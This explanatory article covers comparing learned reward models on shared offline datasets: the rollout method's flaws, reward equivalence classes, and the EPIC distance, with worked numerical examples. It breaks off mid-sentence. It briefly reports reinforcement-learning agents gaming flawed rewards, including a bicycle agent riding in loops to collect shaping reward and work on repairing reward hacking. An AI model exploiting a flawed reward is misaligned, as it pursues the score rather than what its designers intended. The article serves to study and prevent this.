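# Comparing learned reward models on shared offline datasets

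## Judging a reward model without training a policy on it

A reward model is a learned function that scores the behaviour of an AI agent. Researchers fit one to human judgements when they want an agent to pursue a goal that nobody can write down as a formula, such as driving considerately or answering a question helpfully. They then train the agent to earn high scores. The agent can learn bad behaviour from flaws in the reward model, so a developer with several candidates needs to work out which is best. The developer can train an agent on each candidate and observe its behaviour, or score one fixed collection of recorded behaviour with every candidate and compare the scores with a reference. Scoring recorded behaviour usually takes much less computation, and it can expose errors that a trained agent happens not to show. The result depends heavily on what the collection contains and where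 the reference comes from.

### States, actions and returns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers describe the agent's problem as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, and a transition distribution T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. It also has a reward function R(s, a, s′) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

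Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, used a simple flight simulator that makes a good example. A state is a list of 37 numbers: the positions, attitudes, velocities and accelerations of two aircraft. An action sets the pitch, roll, yaw and thrust of one of them, about once a second. One step of this kind (the state before, the action, the state after) is a transition. A sequence of transitions is a trajectory, written τ, and in their formation-flying task it lasts 20 steps. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

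G(τ) = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

Language models fit the same scheme. As Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the reward comes only at the end of the response. One can also treat the whole response as a single action.

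### Learning a reward from people

Textbook reinforcement learning takes the reward function as given. Reward learning has to recover it from people, most often from their choices between pairs of trajectories. People find it easier to say which of two attempts is better than to grade either one on an absolute scale. Most methods connect the choices to the rewards through the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

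P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp((G(τ₂) − G(τ₁)) / β))

- τ₁ and τ₂ are the two trajectories on offer.
- ≻ means "preferred to".
- P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) is the probability that the person picks τ₁.
- G(τ) is the return that the reward model assigns to τ.
- exp is the exponential function.
- β, the temperature, is a positive number for the noise in the answers: near zero the higher return almost always wins, and at large values the choice approaches a coin flip.

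With β = 1, a trajectory whose return is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and one whose return is higher by 3 wins about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the answers people gave as probable as possible under this formula. Since the formula uses only the difference between two returns, two reward models can output quite different numbers and fit the same answers equally well. Comparing their raw outputs is therefore no use. Potential shaping adds to the problem because it changes the rewards without changing the optimal policies.

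Labels are a more direct source than demonstrations. A person assigns a number to each step, and the model learns to predict it by ordinary regression. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts from recordings of an expert and looks for a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. Many functions meet this condition, including one that gives zero reward everywhere, so every such method needs a rule for choosing among them. Kaufmann and colleagues also list practical limits: good demonstrations have to exist, the learner struggles to outdo the demonstrator, and people often do not demonstrate what they would want a machine to do.

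### The rollout method and its faults

Whatever the source of the data, researchers have mostly judged a reward model by its effects. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call this the rollout method, a rollout being one run of a policy. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, break it into three steps:

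1. Learn a reward model.
2. Train a policy to maximise it.
3. Run the policy and add up what it earns under a known, ground-truth reward.

The rollout method is appealing because people ultimately want a good policy, but it takes a lot of computation. In the flight simulator, a standard learning algorithm needed around 50,000 episodes to do well. A single run took nine hours on one graphics processor, and a fair comparison repeats such runs for every model, task and random seed. Faster hardware has not removed the problem. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, a paper of September 2026, rejects the method for its own environments because training any policy there takes too many resources. Wulfe and colleagues also object that in driving or healthcare, running an experimental policy to see what it does may be unacceptable.

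Training a policy on a reward model is also an unreliable way to judge it. The policy can do badly because the reward model is wrong or because the training algorithm failed to optimise a good reward, and the rollouts alone do not show which. Gleave and colleagues call the second case a false negative. The method can also make a learned reward look better than it is. On one of the flight tasks, Bewley and colleagues found that agents using neural-network reward models did slightly better, at the median, than agents with direct access to the true reward. They suspect that the learned rewards gave more helpful guidance along the way. If so, the rollouts partly measured how easy a reward is to optimise, which is useful to know but is not the same as whether the reward is right. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) adds that designers who keep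 adjusting a reward until the rollouts look good may fit it to one algorithm or one configuration of the environment.

False positives are probably the more serious fault, because people rarely investigate a success. Gleave and colleagues give an example in which an agent can reach three states, A, B and C. The user prefers A to B and B to C, but the model has learned the order A, C, B. Suppose the user's reward is 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C, and the model swaps the values for B and C. A policy trained on the model goes to A and earns 2 under the user's reward, as much as a policy trained on the user's reward itself. Its regret, the return lost by using the wrong reward, is zero, so the model passes even though it ranks B and C in the wrong order.

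Now suppose that A becomes unreachable. The policy goes to C, the user's least favourite state, and earns 0 when it could have earned 1. The reward model hasn't changed. Its only error is ranking C above B, which doesn't affect a policy that always reaches A. Comparing the two orderings directly would have shown that they agree on two of the three pairs.

Something similar happens with reward models that researchers train. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) fitted a reward model to a grid world in which the agent earns 1 for reaching and covering a goal block, and 0 otherwise. Tests with altered images suggested that the model had instead learned to output 0 if a goal block is visible anywhere, and 1 otherwise. Policies trained on this model earned almost the same as policies trained on the true reward, even in a second world with two goals, where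 the model's outputs were badly off. But if a world contained an object that deleted the goal blocks when the agent touched it, the model would reward the agent for going there, and the true return would be zero.

Many studies have used an even weaker test, evaluating only the policy trained alongside the reward model. Gleave and colleagues checked this test in a maze, using two versions of a method that learns a reward and a policy together from demonstrations. The jointly trained policies scored −5.4 and −5.1, close to the −5.2 of policies trained on the true reward. But new policies trained from scratch on the learned rewards scored −27 and −31.

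In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues studied the failure more closely in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They froze each learned reward and trained fresh policies on it, 50 for each setting. The more training the original policy received between rounds of preference collection, the better it performed and the worse the fresh policies did. A well-trained policy mostly produces good behaviour, so the preference data contained few examples of bad behaviour or of the transition from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model therefore gave poor guidance to policies starting from scratch, but they did not see the same effect in their small tabular environments.

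Later results are more encouraging. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports the same check on rewards that its method had corrected using feedback. New policies trained on these rewards were near-optimal in simulated traffic control, glucose monitoring and pandemic response. But in glucose monitoring, performance deteriorated when the policy trained for substantially longer than the reward-learning phase had lasted, so a reward model that passes this check may still fail when a policy trains on it for longer.

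### One dataset for every model

Instead of using returns, a researcher could compare each reward model's scores directly with the ground truth on behaviour from the policy trained on that model, called on-policy data. This check is somewhat useful for a single model because it covers what the policy actually does, but it is an unfair way to compare models because each is tested on different data that it helped to produce.

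Testing each reward model on flights by the pilot it trained can even reverse the ranking. Suppose the better model trains a pilot whose flights are all nearly perfect. Their true returns barely differ, so small errors in the model are enough to scramble their order. The worse model trains an erratic pilot whose flights range from adequate to disastrous, and these are easy to tell apart. The worse model's scores may then correlate more strongly with the true returns.

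Researchers still use training data to judge reward models. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) compares the rewards learned by five methods with the environment's own reward, using trajectories encountered during training. On a simulated running task, agreement ranges from 0.02 to 0.88 on a scale from −1 to 1. This wide spread probably reflects real differences between the rewards, but it also depends on the mix of training trajectories. Testing all five on the same separate set of trajectories would remove that influence.

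Policy-independent evaluation is the fairer procedure. The researcher scores one fixed dataset of transitions or trajectories with every reward model and measures how well each set of scores agrees with the same reference, without training a policy on any of the models. Bewley and colleagues, who call it "policy-invariant", did this with 200 shared trajectories for each flight task. A planner with access to the true reward flew those trajectories, so the evaluation is independent only of the policies that the competing models would produce.

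*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* gives a reason for the procedure besides saving the resources needed to train a policy: the comparison covers how a reward ranks all the trajectories, whereas a trained policy shows only the top-ranked ones. This difference is what matters in the case of A, B and C, but the advantage holds only if the dataset includes visits to B and C. Gleave and colleagues point out that any black-box test, including the rollout method, is informative only about the transitions it contains.

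Off-policy evaluation estimates the value of a policy, not the quality of a reward model. *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Policy Evaluation in Fixed-Horizon Offline RL* (2025) formally defines the task as using as few trajectories as possible from one policy to estimate another policy's expected return to within an error ε. To judge a reward model this way, a researcher must still train a policy on it, then estimate from old data the return that policy would get under the true reward. This avoids the danger of running the policy, but the result is still ambiguous, as Wulfe and colleagues object, because a poor result may come from the reward, the policy training or the estimate. The estimates can also be unreliable. Importance sampling, a traditional technique, reweights old trajectories to correct for the mismatch between the two policies, and its variance can be large.

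Offline reinforcement learning also uses stored data, but it trains a policy. The agent learns from a fixed set of recorded transitions without acting in the environment during training. A reward function must first label those transitions, as *TROFI* (Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues, 2025) notes, so the resulting policy may seem like a good test of the reward function.

On some datasets that test is nearly useless. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) describes an experiment that replaced every reward in a set of popular benchmarks with zero or a constant. Policies trained only on expert data often still reached expert performance, because many offline algorithms behave much like plain imitation. Performance dropped significantly when the data were random or covered several tasks. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) therefore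 recommends testing reward learning on benchmarks where a trivial reward substantially lowers performance. More recently, Sestini and colleagues found in their own experiments that the agent's value estimates matched its actual returns only when the reward was well engineered and easy to learn. Offline training can therefore be sensitive to the reward, but evaluators need to confirm this for the dataset they are using before they draw conclusions from the result.

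### Where the reference comes from

Benchmarks usually judge a learned reward model by its agreement with a known reward. For formation flying, Bewley and colleagues defined this reward as minus the sum of the distance to the other aircraft, 0.05 times the closing speed, and 10 times the angle between the two aircraft's upward axes. A program can then score any trajectory exactly and answer the preference questions in place of a human. This makes experiments easy to run and repeat, although Bewley and colleagues concede that a perfectly rational respondent is an unrealistic substitute for a human.

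Michaud and colleagues identify a deeper difficulty. People use reward learning when they cannot specify the reward by hand, so there is no known reward to compare against in the cases where reward learning is needed. Success against a known reward is evidence about a learning method, but it does not show whether the particular model that the method later produces from real human data is any good.

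Gleave and colleagues suggest that benchmark builders fit a reward model to a large body of human data and use it as a proxy for the true reward when they evaluate methods that learned from smaller or different data. The builders collect the data once, and everyone can use the resulting model. Errors in the proxy carry over into every comparison, but their effect is bounded if the measure of disagreement satisfies the triangle inequality, as the EPIC distance does. If the proxy is within ε of the true reward, a model's distance from the true reward is at most its distance from the proxy plus ε. However, ε is hard to know for real human preferences, and a model that shares the proxy's mistakes will look better than it is.

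Comparing a reward function with human rankings requires no reference reward. Muslimani and colleagues ask a person to rank trajectories, or mixtures of trajectories, and check whether the reward function puts them in the same order. In their driving example, a reward function gives a safe drive a return of 10, a parked car 0 and a crash −50. A car that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes one time in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the function ranks it above the parked car. Most people would presumably prefer the parked car, so comparing the two rankings would reveal the fault before anyone trained a policy.

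In a study of 11 practitioners on one toy problem, access to this measure of agreement raised by 41% the rate at which they picked reward functions that trained good policies, compared with seeing the reward functions alone. The result is encouraging, though the study was small. The method also requires people to supply rankings that are consistent with one another, and it tests only the items they ranked.

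Without any reference, a researcher can still compare the models with each other. Gleave and colleagues propose grouping reward models that come from different techniques or data, on the reasoning that a larger cluster is more likely to be correct because several methods arrived at a similar answer. That is reasonable when the methods are independent, but models that learned from the same preference data can all inherit the same mistake and form the largest cluster because of it.

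## Which reward functions count as equivalent

Comparing a reward model with a reference or another reward model requires a rule for when the two agree, and that rule cannot be that their raw outputs match.

### Why a plain numerical difference misleads

Two reward functions can have the same best policies and still be far apart under the obvious measure, L2 distance. This is the square root of the sum of squared differences between the two rewards over all transitions. In the earlier example, the user's reward R is 2 for state A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Multiplying R by 100 gives 200, 100 and 0. The best policies stay the same, but the L2 distance between R and 100R is about 221.

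The reward 0.01R has values 0.02, 0.01 and 0, so it sends the agent to A, while −0.01R has values −0.02, −0.01 and 0 and sends it to C. The L2 distance between them is only about 0.04. If 0.01R were the ground-truth reward, a researcher using L2 distance would rate −0.01R as an excellent model and 100R as a terrible one. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that rewards can be arbitrarily far apart in L2 distance even when they order all policies identically, and arbitrarily close when they order them oppositely.

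A useful measure therefore has to ignore changes that make no difference to which policies are better. There are four standard ones.

### Scaling and shifting

Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant c multiplies the return of every trajectory by c. Every policy's expected return is also multiplied by c, so the ranking of policies stays the same. A negative constant would reverse the ranking, and zero would make all policies equally good.

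Adding a constant c to every reward also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged if the task never ends and the discount factor γ is below 1. Every trajectory's return rises by the same amount, c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ), which is 100 when c = 1 and γ = 0.99.

Adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best when the agent's behaviour decides how long an episode lasts. In a maze where the episode ends at the exit, an extra 1 per step rewards the agent for staying inside. The formal theory avoids this problem by treating the end of an episode as a terminal state in which the agent remains forever and receives zero reward. Under that treatment, adding 1 only to the steps before the end is not a constant shift. An evaluator should check whether episode length depends on the agent's behaviour, because if it does, a measure that ignores constant shifts may miss a real fault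 in a reward model.

### Potential shaping

Designers often add extra rewards to guide an agent towards a distant goal, but these can teach the wrong behaviour. In a 1998 case, researchers teaching an agent to ride a bicycle rewarded it for progress towards the goal, and the agent learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward forever. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified a kind of extra reward that cannot have this effect. The designer picks a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to each state, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′.

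Almost everything cancels when these extra rewards are part of a return. Over three steps they come to:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The γΦ(s₁) from the first step cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and γ²Φ(s₂) cancels the same way. After T steps the total is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks towards zero as T grows, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't choose its starting state, so on average every policy's return changes by the same amount. In episodes that end, Φ must be zero in the terminal state for the same argument to hold. For a language model the starting state is the prompt, so shaping can move the scores of all responses to one prompt up or down together.

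A loop between two states shows why the agent can't exploit the extra reward. Let Φ be 0 in X and 10 in Y, with γ = 0.9. Moving from X to Y adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and moving back adds 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10. The second step is discounted by 0.9, so the round trip is worth 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. A designer who gave the 9 for reaching Y but no penalty for leaving would repeat the bicycle mistake, because an agent could collect a discounted total of about 47 by circling forever.

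Adding a constant c to every reward is a special case of potential shaping, with Φ set to −c/(1 − γ) in every state. Gleave and colleagues note that this fails without discounting, because a constant potential then adds nothing to the reward.

Potential shaping does not change the ordering of policies, but it can change the ordering of individual trajectories that start in different states, because each trajectory's return decreases by the potential of its own starting state, Φ(s₀). Ng and colleagues studied shaping because it can make learning much faster. The same policies remain best after shaping, but a training algorithm may find them easily with one version of a reward and not at all with another.

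### S′-redistribution

A reward may depend on where an action happens to lead. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, observe that only the average over next states affects a policy's expected return. They call a change that keeps this average fixed S′-redistribution. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ differ by S′-redistribution if, for every state s and action a,

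E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)]

where S′ is the next state, drawn from the transition distribution T(s′ | s, a), and E is the expected value.

Suppose a step across ice succeeds 80% of the time and ends in a slip 20% of the time. One reward function gives 1 in either case. Another gives 0 for success and 5 for a slip, so its average is also 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1. The agent can't choose whether it slips, so every policy has the same expected return under both functions. Rewards for impossible transitions can take any value, because they never contribute to the average.

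If the reward depends only on the state and action, S′-redistribution can't change anything. It also can change almost nothing when a language model writes text, because the chosen token completely determines the next state.

Unlike scaling and shaping, S′-redistribution is harmless only under particular dynamics. If the ice gets slippery enough that half of all steps end in a slip, the first reward still averages 1, but the second averages 2.5. Given a safe alternative worth 2, an agent trained on the first reward would avoid the ice, while one trained on the second would walk onto it.

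Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the old and new dynamics differ, some redistribution of reward that was harmless under the old dynamics produces any chosen expected reward under the new ones. In the ice example, a reward of about 68.3 for success and −268.3 for a slip averages 1 when slips happen 20% of the time and −100 when they happen half the time. If data from the original environment reveal only expected rewards, they can't rule out such a function.

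### Three notions of sameness

Whether two reward functions count as equivalent depends on what they have to agree about, and in how many environments.

The strictest definition of equivalence in common use requires two reward functions to have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same states, actions and discount factor. Positive scaling and potential shaping guarantee this. Ng and colleagues also proved that for any added reward that is not potential shaping, there is some environment and some original reward for which adding it leads to suboptimal policies. No other addition is therefore guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies unless something is known about the environment.

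Under a different definition, two reward functions are equivalent if they put all policies, including bad ones, in the same order in one fixed environment. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this happens exactly when the functions differ by positive scaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution, in any combination. The result assumes that there are finitely many states and actions and that the agent can reach every state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, add that under these assumptions, if the orders match for one starting distribution, they match for all.

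The most lenient notion also fixes one environment, but requires only the same optimal policies. Two reward functions meet it exactly when there is a function ψ over states such that, for every state and action,

E[R₂(s, a, S′) + γψ(S′)] ≤ ψ(s)

with equality if and only if a is an optimal action under R₁. Here ψ(s) is the best return available from s under R₂. The optimal actions have to achieve it, and all other actions have to fall short, but they can fall short by any amount. The model that swapped the user's values for B and C passes this test wherever A is available, although it orders policies that go to B and C the wrong way round.

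Gleave and colleagues give an example with two reward functions, Path and Cliff, on a three-by-three grid. If every move goes where the agent intends, the two have the same optimal policy, which uses the middle row. If the agent may slip in the wrong direction, their optimal policies differ. The optimal policy for Cliff now uses the top row, which incurs a penalty of 1 but avoids the risk of falling into a cliff with a penalty of 4. As a rough guide, ignoring whatever happens after a fall, the detour is worthwhile once the chance of falling exceeds one in four.

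Path and Cliff are equivalent if equivalence means having the same optimal policies on the grid without slipping, but not if it means having the same optimal policies in every environment. Even without slipping, they order some of the suboptimal policies differently. A slip only moves the agent to a neighbouring cell, and both functions already assign a reward to that move on the ordinary grid. If those rewards differed only by scaling and shaping, the optimal policies would also match on the slippery grid, which they don't.

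| What the two rewards must share | Changes that preserve it | Ice rewards, 20% slips | Path and Cliff, no slipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal policies in every environment | Scaling, shaping | Different | Different |
| Order of all policies in one environment | Scaling, shaping, S′-redistribution | Same | Different |
| Optimal policies in one environment | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | Same | Same |

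Sharing optimal policies in one environment is usually too weak a standard for judging reward models. It has the same blind spot as the rollout method, and training often stops short of an optimal policy. For this reason, Skalse and colleagues suggest that it may be prudent to preserve the whole order of policies. Requiring agreement in every environment makes sense if the model will be used in a new one, such as on a real robot after training in a simulator, but it penalises redistributed rewards even when the dynamics will never change.

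The choice also affects how fairly an evaluation treats different learning methods. Skalse and colleagues worked out what each kind of data leaves undetermined even when there is an unlimited amount of it:

- Demonstrations from a perfectly optimal expert determine, at best, which actions are optimal. Two models fitted to them can order the remaining policies differently, and neither has made a mistake.
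- Demonstrations from an expert who chooses better actions more often, according to a known formula, determine the reward up to potential shaping and S′-redistribution.
- Comparisons between pieces of trajectories, with Bradley-Terry noise of known temperature, determine the reward of every possible transition.

These limits apply even when the data are generated exactly as the method assumes. Real human data are finite and don't follow the assumed formulas, so a learned reward model will usually contain other errors too.

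### Distances that ignore harmless differences

An equivalence test gives only a yes or a no. One could turn it into a distance by assigning 0 to equivalent rewards and 1 to all others, but practically every learned model would score 1. Ranking models requires a distance that grows with the size of the disagreement. Researchers generally want it to be a pseudometric, which is a function d that satisfies four conditions for any reward functions R₁, R₂ and R₃:

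- d(R₁, R₂) is never negative.
- d(R₁, R₁) = 0.
- d(R₁, R₂) = d(R₂, R₁).
- d(R₁, R₃) ≤ d(R₁, R₂) + d(R₂, R₃), the triangle inequality.

A pseudometric suits rewards better than an ordinary metric, which allows a distance of zero only between identical functions. An ordinary metric would therefore put a nonzero distance between R and 100R, even though they rank policies identically. A pseudometric is still symmetric, which is useful when a researcher compares two learned models and has no reason to treat either as the reference.

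Practical measures of the distance between reward functions bring each function to a standard form and a standard size before comparing them. Gleave and colleagues show that without a standard size, the smallest L2 distance between any equivalent of one function and any equivalent of the other is always zero, because both can be scaled down until they almost vanish. The EPIC distance ignores differences in scaling and shaping. The STARC metrics of Skalse and colleagues also ignore S′-redistribution, so they need the environment's dynamics.

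### Using a cheap proxy for an expensive reference

The triangle inequality is useful when the reference reward is hard to query. In one simple task, even a quick, low-precision set of 25 EPIC comparisons took Gleave and colleagues about 17 million reward queries, far more than a person could answer, though a program could do so easily. A proxy reward P, fitted once to a limited number of answers, avoids the need to put all those queries to a person.

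If P is within ε of the true reward R, a model M is at most ε further from R than from P. The triangle inequality also limits the error the other way, since the route from M to P through R gives d(M, P) ≤ d(M, R) + ε. The distance to the proxy is therefore never wrong by more than ε in either direction:

d(M, P) − ε ≤ d(M, R) ≤ d(M, P) + ε

This is enough to rank two models when their distances from the proxy differ by more than 2ε. For example, if two models lie 0.10 and 0.25 from the proxy and ε is 0.05, their distances from the true reward are between 0.05 and 0.15 and between 0.20 and 0.30, so the model nearer the proxy must also be nearer the true reward. If ε is 0.10, the ranges become 0 to 0.20 and 0.15 to 0.35, which overlap, so the order could be reversed.

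If the proxy differs from the reference only in ways that d ignores, ε is zero and every model is exactly as far from the proxy as from the true reward, even though their values differ. But all the distances, including ε, must be computed with the same measure on the same coverage distribution. A proxy that matches the reference on one dataset may differ from it substantially on another, and the bound then no longer applies.

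## Correlating rewards transition by transition

The simplest way to compare a reward model with a reference on a shared dataset is to compute the correlation between their rewards across all transitions. Scaling or shifting a reward doesn't change the correlation, but potential shaping can change it completely. The EPIC distance of Gleave and colleagues removes the shaping before computing the correlation.

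### Raw correlation

Pearson correlation measures how closely two lists follow a straight line when plotted against each other. For a reference reward R and a model M it is

ρ(R, M) = E[(R − μ_R)(M − μ_M)] / (σ_R σ_M)

where E averages over the transitions in the dataset, μ_R and μ_M are the mean rewards, and σ_R and σ_M are the standard deviations. The result is 1 if M equals R times a positive constant plus another constant, and −1 if the first constant is negative.

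Spearman correlation replaces each reward with its rank in the list, giving tied rewards their average rank, and then computes the Pearson correlation of the ranks. It therefore doesn't change when the gaps between rewards change, as long as the rewards stay in the same order.

Spearman correlation ignores the sizes of the gaps between rewards, which is sometimes helpful. Suppose the reference rewards for four transitions are 1, 2, 3 and −100, where the last is a crash, and a model outputs 3, 2, 1 and −100. The Pearson correlation is 0.9995, because almost all the variation comes from the crash. The Spearman correlation is only 0.2, which better reflects how badly the model orders the ordinary steps.

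But the gaps matter to an agent, because it adds rewards up. Take two trajectories of two steps each, and a model that outputs the square of the true reward:

| | True rewards | True return | Model's rewards | Model's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trajectory | 3, 3 | 6 | 9, 9 | 18 |
| Second trajectory | 5, 0 | 5 | 25, 0 | 25 |

The returns are undiscounted. Squaring keeps the four rewards in the same order, so the Spearman correlation is exactly 1. The Pearson correlation is about 0.94. The model looks excellent by both measures, but it assigns the higher return to the wrong trajectory.

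A Spearman correlation of 1 guarantees that the model ranks single transitions in the same order as the reference, but it doesn't guarantee the order of longer trajectories. A Pearson correlation of exactly 1 means that the model's rewards are a scaled and shifted copy of the reference rewards on every transition in the dataset, so any two trajectories of equal length built from those transitions also keep their order. A Pearson correlation of 0.94 doesn't guarantee that trajectories keep their order.

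### How shaping distorts the correlation

Consider an environment with two states, 1 and 2, and one action, which can lead to either state. The discount factor γ is 0.5. The reward R is 1 for entering state 2 and 0 for entering state 1. Now shape R with the potential Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = 4, which adds 0.5 × Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward:

| Transition | R | Added by shaping | Shaped reward R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
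| 1→1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1→2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2→1 | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| 2→2 | 1 | −2 | −1 |

R and R′ are equivalent, but if the dataset contains each transition equally often, their Pearson correlation is only 0.6 and their Spearman correlation is about 0.45. If Φ(2) is −4 instead, the Pearson correlation drops to −0.24, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that the rewards mildly disagree.

This can happen even when no one intends to shape a reward. Suppose two programmers both reward the agent for being in state 2 and differ only in when they give the reward. One gives a reward of 1 for entering state 2, and the other gives 1 for every step that starts there. The rewards over the four transitions are (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and their correlation is 0. Yet the second reward is half the first plus potential shaping, with Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = −1.

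Shaping can also hide a real disagreement. R and −R rank policies in opposite orders, but shaping both with Φ(1) = 0 and Φ(2) = 40 gives the rewards (0, 21, −40, −19) and (0, 19, −40, −21). Their correlation is 0.999 because the shaping terms they share are much larger than the terms on which they differ.

### The canonical form

EPIC stands for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison. Its first step, canonicalisation, rewrites each reward function so that all shaped versions of it become identical. Gleave and colleagues define the canonical form as

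C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

- s, a and s′ are the state, action and next state of the transition being rewritten.
- S and S′ are random states, which the researcher draws independently from one distribution over states, D_S.
- A is a random action from a distribution over actions, D_A.
- E averages over S, A and S′.

The three added terms are averages of rewards: from the next state s′, from the present state s, and over everything. To see why they work, shape R with a potential Φ and let m be the average of Φ over D_S. Each term of the canonical form then changes as follows:

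- R(s, a, s′) gains γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).
- The average of γR(s′, A, S′) gains γ²m − γΦ(s′), which cancels the γΦ(s′) above.
- The average of −R(s, A, S′) gains Φ(s) − γm, which cancels the −Φ(s).
- The average of −γR(S, A, S′) gains γm − γ²m, which cancels what remains.

The changes add up to zero, so the shaped and unshaped rewards have the same canonical form. Adding a constant k to every reward doesn't change the canonical form either, because the four terms change by k, γk, −k and −γk.

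The canonical form is a shaped version of R, apart from a constant. When γ is below 1, it is the only shaped version whose average reward from every state is zero, with the action and next state drawn from D_A and D_S. Canonicalising a reward therefore removes the part that depends only on the current state and adjusts for the next state.

Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that the cancellation requires S and S′ to have the same distribution. If they don't, γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S′)] is left over. This does little harm on its own, because the leftover is the same for every transition and adding a constant doesn't affect the Pearson correlation.

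The formula doesn't use the transition distribution T, because it draws the random next state S′ from D_S regardless of the agent's state and action. The canonical form therefore stays the same if the environment's dynamics change, which suits the strictest definition of equivalence. For the same reason, EPIC treats the two ice rewards as different. It also has to query each reward on transitions that may be impossible, where a learned model's outputs may mean little.

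### The two-state example in full

Let D_S give each of the two states a probability of one half. For the original reward R, the average reward out of each state is (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, so the overall average is also 0.5. The added terms then sum to 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.5 for every transition, which turns (0, 1, 0, 1) into (−0.5, 0.5, −0.5, 0.5).

For the shaped reward R′, the average out of state 1 is (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5, the average out of state 2 is (−4 − 1)/2 = −2.5, and the overall average is −0.5. The added terms now differ between transitions:

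| Transition | R′ | Plus 0.5 × average from s′ | Minus average from s | Minus 0.5 × overall average | Canonical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→1 | 0 | +0.75 | −1.5 | +0.25 | −0.5 |
| 1→2 | 3 | −1.25 | −1.5 | +0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2→1 | −4 | +0.75 | +2.5 | +0.25 | −0.5 |
| 2→2 | −1 | −1.25 | +2.5 | +0.25 | 0.5 |

The canonical forms of R and R′ are identical. Their correlation is 1, where the raw correlation was 0.6.

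The same calculation corrects the correlations in the other cases. The reward for steps that start in state 2 has the canonical form (−0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25), half that of R, so its correlation with R rises from 0 to 1. The heavily shaped versions of R and −R have canonical forms with opposite signs, so their correlation falls from 0.999 to −1.

### From the canonical forms to a distance

EPIC's second step computes the Pearson distance between the canonical forms:

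D_EPIC(R_A, R_B) = √((1 − ρ(C(R_A), C(R_B))) / 2)

The correlation is taken over transitions from the coverage distribution D, in practice the shared dataset. The distance is 0 for R and R′ in the two-state example, and 1 for R and −R.

Wulfe and colleagues note that canonicalisation draws S, A and S′ independently, while the correlation uses them jointly, as they occur in D. A transition absent from D can still influence the result, because its reward may enter the canonicalisation averages.

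The square root makes the distance rise steeply as the correlation drops below 1. A correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1, and a correlation of 0.5 gives 0.5. Two unrelated rewards are about 0.71 apart, and a distance of 1 means perfect opposition. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, Gleave and colleagues found an EPIC distance of around 0.71 between rewards for running and rewards for backflips, so the two kinds of reward were almost uncorrelated on the transitions tested. The grid rewards Path and Cliff are 0.27 apart, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.85.

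EPIC inherits the triangle inequality from L2 distance, because the Pearson distance is half the L2 distance between standardised rewards. Standardising a list of canonical rewards means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The average squared difference between two standardised lists is 2(1 − ρ), which is four times the square of the Pearson distance.

### Estimating the distance from two batches

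With a handful of states, a researcher can compute every average exactly. In larger environments Gleave and colleagues estimate them with two batches of samples:

1. Draw a batch B_V of N_V transitions from the coverage distribution D.
2. Draw a second batch B_M of N_M pairs (x, u), where x is a state from D_S and u is an action from D_A.
3. For each transition in B_V, estimate the canonical reward under both reward functions, using the pairs in B_M to compute the averages.
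4. Compute the Pearson distance between the two lists of canonical rewards.

The estimate in the third step is

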